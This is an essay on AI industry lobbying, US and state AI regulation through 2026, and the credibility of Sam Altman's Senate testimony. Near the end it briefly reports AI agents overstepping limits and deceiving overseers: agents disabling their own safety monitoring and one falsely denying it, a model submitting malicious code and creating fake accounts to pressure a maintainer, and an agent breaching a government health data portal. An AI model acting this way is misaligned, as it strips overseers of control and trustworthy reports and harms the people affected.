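These figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Most of the races the committees entered were for safe seats that their candidates were going to win anyway. In her later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White used this to explain how the industries could deny that they had lost. Their candidates won all the easy races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

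The AI groups' biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, also lost, as did most of the Republicans they supported (Stan, 2026). Public First, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as would be expected from an opponent of the groups.

The election results are a poor measure of influence. Democrats won both the House and the Senate, so a Republican with AI money could have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. According to WIRED's description of its post-election episode, Trump's own supporters blamed him and the war with Iran for the losses, and more than $400 million from Elon Musk's super PAC was largely wasted. A donor who backs certain winners in safe seats isn't necessarily making a mistake, because those candidates will vote on AI bills in January and know who helped them.

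Voters' views on data centers are much clearer. According to the same description, they chose restrictions in 39 of 40 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centers shaped several key races. Members of Congress who want to regulate AI now have some evidence that voters will reward regulation, and this may matter more than the industry's record in individual races.

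### Oversight, and the case of Anthropic

By then the companies could rely less on the administration. In May 2026 WIRED's *Trump Pivots On AI Regulation* covered "surprising reports" that the administration was reversing its stance on AI safety, when the White House was considering whether to make sharing safety-test results mandatory again.

A government captured by AI companies would have had no reason to consider the testing order. But Zuckerberg and Sacks helped talk Trump out of signing it, which is the best evidence that access can change a decision. By June 4 he had signed an AI safety order after all, and WIRED's new hosts promised to explain why it was "underwhelming". The magazine is hard on the industry, but their opinion fits an order that had lost its strongest parts before Trump signed it.

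The companies still ended up with more oversight than they had in 2025, including the voluntary reviews that Altman praised. Lobbying seems to have softened the policy without stopping it. In November the administration also made a rule to keep Chinese companies from renting AI chips, which takes customers away from American firms that rent them out.

Anthropic's experience is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI companies control the government. The company asked the Pentagon to accept restrictions that would have kept Claude out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It was then designated a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products in government work.

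On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

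AI companies have competing interests, and punishing Anthropic may have helped its rivals, as OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon suggests. But the reasoning in the ruling would be just as dangerous to OpenAI, which can also influence the models it sells. It is hard to see why companies that controlled federal policy would have wanted that precedent.

These cases suggest that AI companies have the most influence when a decision belongs to a few people in the White House who already want light regulation. They have done worse when Congress had to vote in public, and worst when a company tried to limit what the military could do.

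### What the states kept

The December order did not eliminate the state laws either. California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires them to report within 72 hours. Illinois passed its own law in July 2026, seven months after Trump's order, and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

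The order's threat of a lawsuit or lost broadband money may still have discouraged some states from passing laws, though such cases are hard to count. Fenwick had told companies to expect a period of legal uncertainty while states pushed back. Even so, three large states have kept or added rules that the industry's allies spent 2025 trying to prevent.

The argument in Congress has moved away from the moratorium. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety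 standards. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by December 4, 2026. Democrats take over both chambers in January, but Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

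## Whether AI companies' public claims can be trusted

Members of Congress depend on AI companies to tell them what the technology can do and how dangerous it is. "In Sam Altman We Trust?", the December 5, 2024 episode of Calore's show, asked how far to believe OpenAI's chief executive, the best-known person making such claims. WIRED's description calls Altman "the king of generative artificial intelligence" and asks whether he is the person to guide its development. Calore, Goode and Schiffer followed his life from the Midwest through startups and venture capital to OpenAI, where he lost his job and got it back. That history can show whether he has kept his word, but not whether he is right about AI. The description doesn't say what the hosts concluded.

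"The Showdown Between Elon Musk and Sam Altman" followed on February 20, 2025. Its description names no hosts, though it ran in the Thursday slot that Calore shared. It traces the feud to a friendship in OpenAI's early days as a nonprofit research lab. Musk's main complaint is that OpenAI gave up that nonprofit mission for money. He has a stake in the dispute because he owns a competitor, xAI, whose lawsuit against OpenAI and Apple was on a WIRED reading list that August. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had no rival lab to promote, had told senators in 2023 that OpenAI had drifted from its mission.

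Two other episodes dealt with promises listeners could check. In January 2025, the hosts compared their experiences after a week of using AI assistants and asked whether AI had become more helpful than a human expert. On September 4, Calore and Goode talked with reporter Kate Knibbs about gambling companies that promise their AI agents will help users make better bets. A bookmaker makes money when its customers lose, so that promise deserves some suspicion. Schiffer and Feiger hosted the October episode "Are We In An AI Bubble?" without Calore.

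### Altman before the Senate

What a company tells Congress about systems it hasn't built yet is much harder to check than its claims about an assistant that anyone can try for a week. Altman's two appearances before the Senate show how much such testimony can change.

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" as models grew more powerful. He suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain capability level, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should be able to take a license away, Altman agreed.

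Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for specific rules. Altman proposed a licensing agency, a set of safety standards, and independent audits. A model would have to pass certain tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

He limited the proposal when Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any license could cover so vast a tool. He said the licenses were for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across many fields, rather than for the models of 2023, and that such systems might take a long time to arrive. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. But the companies disagreed about how to regulate AI. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

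Two years later, on May 8, 2025, Altman testified before the Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". His written statement, published as *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), never mentions licenses or a new agency. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) for Tech Policy Press.

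Cruz practically prompted that answer with his wording, and Lima-Strong's summary makes the answer broader than it was. Lima-Strong wrote that Altman rejected proposals that developers vet their own systems before release, but Cruz had asked about government approval. Later in the hearing, Altman called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process.

Still, a license that depends on passing tests before release is a form of prior approval. Altman could have said that a narrow license for the most powerful models was different from what Cruz described. Senator Brian Schatz gave him a chance to do so moments later by asking whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't and that some policy was good, but he didn't propose the license again.

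| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A license for models above a level of capability | "Disastrous", if heavy-handed |
| Safety standards | Tests that a model must pass before release | Industry works them out, then government may adopt them |
| Outside testing | Required audits | Useful, in answer to a question about voluntary testing |
| Self-regulation alone | Not enough | Not enough |
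| Arrival of AGI | "May take a long time" | During Trump's term |

Altman argued in 2025 that AI depends on computing infrastructure, algorithms and data, and that if American rules restricted any of these too tightly, people would use a better product from somewhere else. He also complained of delay, citing a running joke among OpenAI's staff about announcing a great new feature that was "not available in the EU". He thought it would be "quite bad" to have to comply with fifty sets of state rules, though he accepted a single light federal framework.

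Altman was also nervous about setting standards too early. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set them. The other three said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). He told Schatz that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he had learned more about how the world works.

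These arguments all concern the burden of regulation, and none of them implies that the danger had shrunk. Foreign competition wasn't new either, since Altman had agreed with Graham in 2023 that China was doing AI research. Altman had wanted licenses in place as AGI approached, and by 2025 he was telling senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching it before Trump left office in January 2029. By his own earlier reasoning, licensing had become more urgent. He may have decided that losing the race to China was the greater danger, which would be a coherent position, but he didn't make that comparison in his answers to Cruz and Schatz.

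### Warnings as marketing

Fortune (2025) called Altman's second testimony "worlds away" from his first. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the AI commentator thezvi guessed that Altman was simply representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood.

Drummond, speaking only for herself, went further that July in the interview with Evan Osnos of *The New Yorker* that WNYC Studios broadcast. Osnos asked how AI companies had gone from calling the technology dangerous to calling it inevitable. She answered that a lot of the catastrophizing, though not all of it, "was marketing". She said that a company raising billions of dollars wants its product to sound powerful, and that talk of doomsday persuaded the public and other companies' chief executives that AI was serious. She added that public relations tactics change when the market does.

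Drummond's main example was Altman's warning that AI would bring widespread fraud because it can imitate people. Altman also oversees World ID, which scans people's irises to give them a digital identity, so he was describing a problem that one of his own companies offers to solve. Drummond advised asking what incentive anyone talking about AI has, and whether they run an AI company or do research independently of the industry. She admitted that even she finds it hard to tell what is really happening from marketing.

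Her theory fits the timing of Altman's statements. In 2023, senators of both parties regretted not having regulated social media, and Altman proposed regulating AI. In 2025, the committee's chairman wanted speed, and Altman warned against delay. By September 2026, the White House had turned toward oversight, and Altman told Axios that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved.

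In that interview he also said he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework after his 2023 testimony. He blamed its failure partly on the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation. He had pressed the same concern on senators in 2025, so he bears a small part of the responsibility.

Even the request for a license may have suited OpenAI. Axios reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic support rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Altman told Kennedy in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which rules out one motive at that time but not others, such as wanting his company to win.

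On this theory, Altman warns of danger to advertise how powerful his models are and plays it down to fend off regulation, so almost anything he says fits. The theory may accurately describe his motives, but a senator can't use it to work out which of his statements are false.

### What a motive can show

A statement supports a claim only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to make it if the claim were true. If a chief executive would call his models powerful whether or not they were, his saying so is no evidence either way, and listeners should rely on the other evidence. A motive to make a claim can leave the speaker's testimony with no weight, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

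World ID is a good example. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the 2023 hearing by playing a speech in what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. AI imitation was therefore a real problem, regardless of what Altman was selling. But his interest in World ID is a good reason to want independent advice on whether people should let his company scan their eyes.

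The people with the most to gain often know the most, because they have seen models that nobody outside the company has. Preferring independent voices means losing some of that knowledge. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus would have passed Drummond's test far better than Altman. But Marcus said AGI was not that close and guessed it was 50 years away, which looks much too long after what AI did in 2026.

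Drummond's question also applies to WIRED. The magazine has gained subscribers while covering the industry as an adversary, so it has something to gain when readers doubt AI companies' claims. But having an interest doesn't make either Drummond wrong about Altman or Altman wrong about AI.

### The claims in late 2026

Altman's 2025 written testimony contains several forecasts that people outside OpenAI can now check. He said the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), put the fall at about 13-fold, so he slightly understated it.

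He also said that in 2026 AI "may unlock a new wave of scientific breakthroughs" by designing experiments on climate, health and national security. Breakthroughs did come, but the most striking were in mathematics, which needs no experiments. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to boast about the result, but a computer has checked the proof, so believing it doesn't require trusting the company.

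A month later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Researchers normally want credit for their ideas, so this admission is more credible than a company's praise of its own model.

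The agents came more slowly. Altman had promised that OpenAI would release agents in 2025 that could make doctor's appointments and help run a business. The company released early ones that year, but Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents that can send email and make purchases unprompted, launched only in September 2026 and reached subscribers paying $20 a month in December.

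Later incidents suggest that the warnings were more than marketing. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A company might conceivably publish such cases to make its agents sound formidable, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no models to sell, also reported troubling behavior. In a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm, and none of these incidents comes close to the catastrophes that people had in mind in 2023, but they are the kind of behavior that Altman's proposed tests were supposed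 to catch before release.

His reassurances have held up less well. He told senators in 2025 that OpenAI led the industry in transparency. In June 2026 one of its agents breached an Australian government health data portal, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Altman also said that AI's false answers, or hallucinations, were "getting much better". The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A month earlier, the figure for one of Google's models was 4%. Altman may still be right that models make fewer errors overall, since a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer occasions to guess. But Google's result shows that so much guessing is avoidable.

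In July 2025, Osnos raised the prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. Drummond didn't believe it would happen within 12 to 18 months, and she was right. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement in August 2026, although employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Amodei's prediction ran to 2030, so Drummond was answering a stronger claim than the one he had made.

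Altman's claim that prior approval would be disastrous is harder to judge, because Congress has never required it. The closest precedent is the voluntary review of Astra before its release, under a framework that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. Axios reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for its cyber capabilities, so it was the kind of system the 2023 license was meant to cover. Altman said that OpenAI "of course" took part. A compulsory process could be slower and could block a release, which this one apparently could not. But OpenAI still released Astra after the review, and had released a successor by November.
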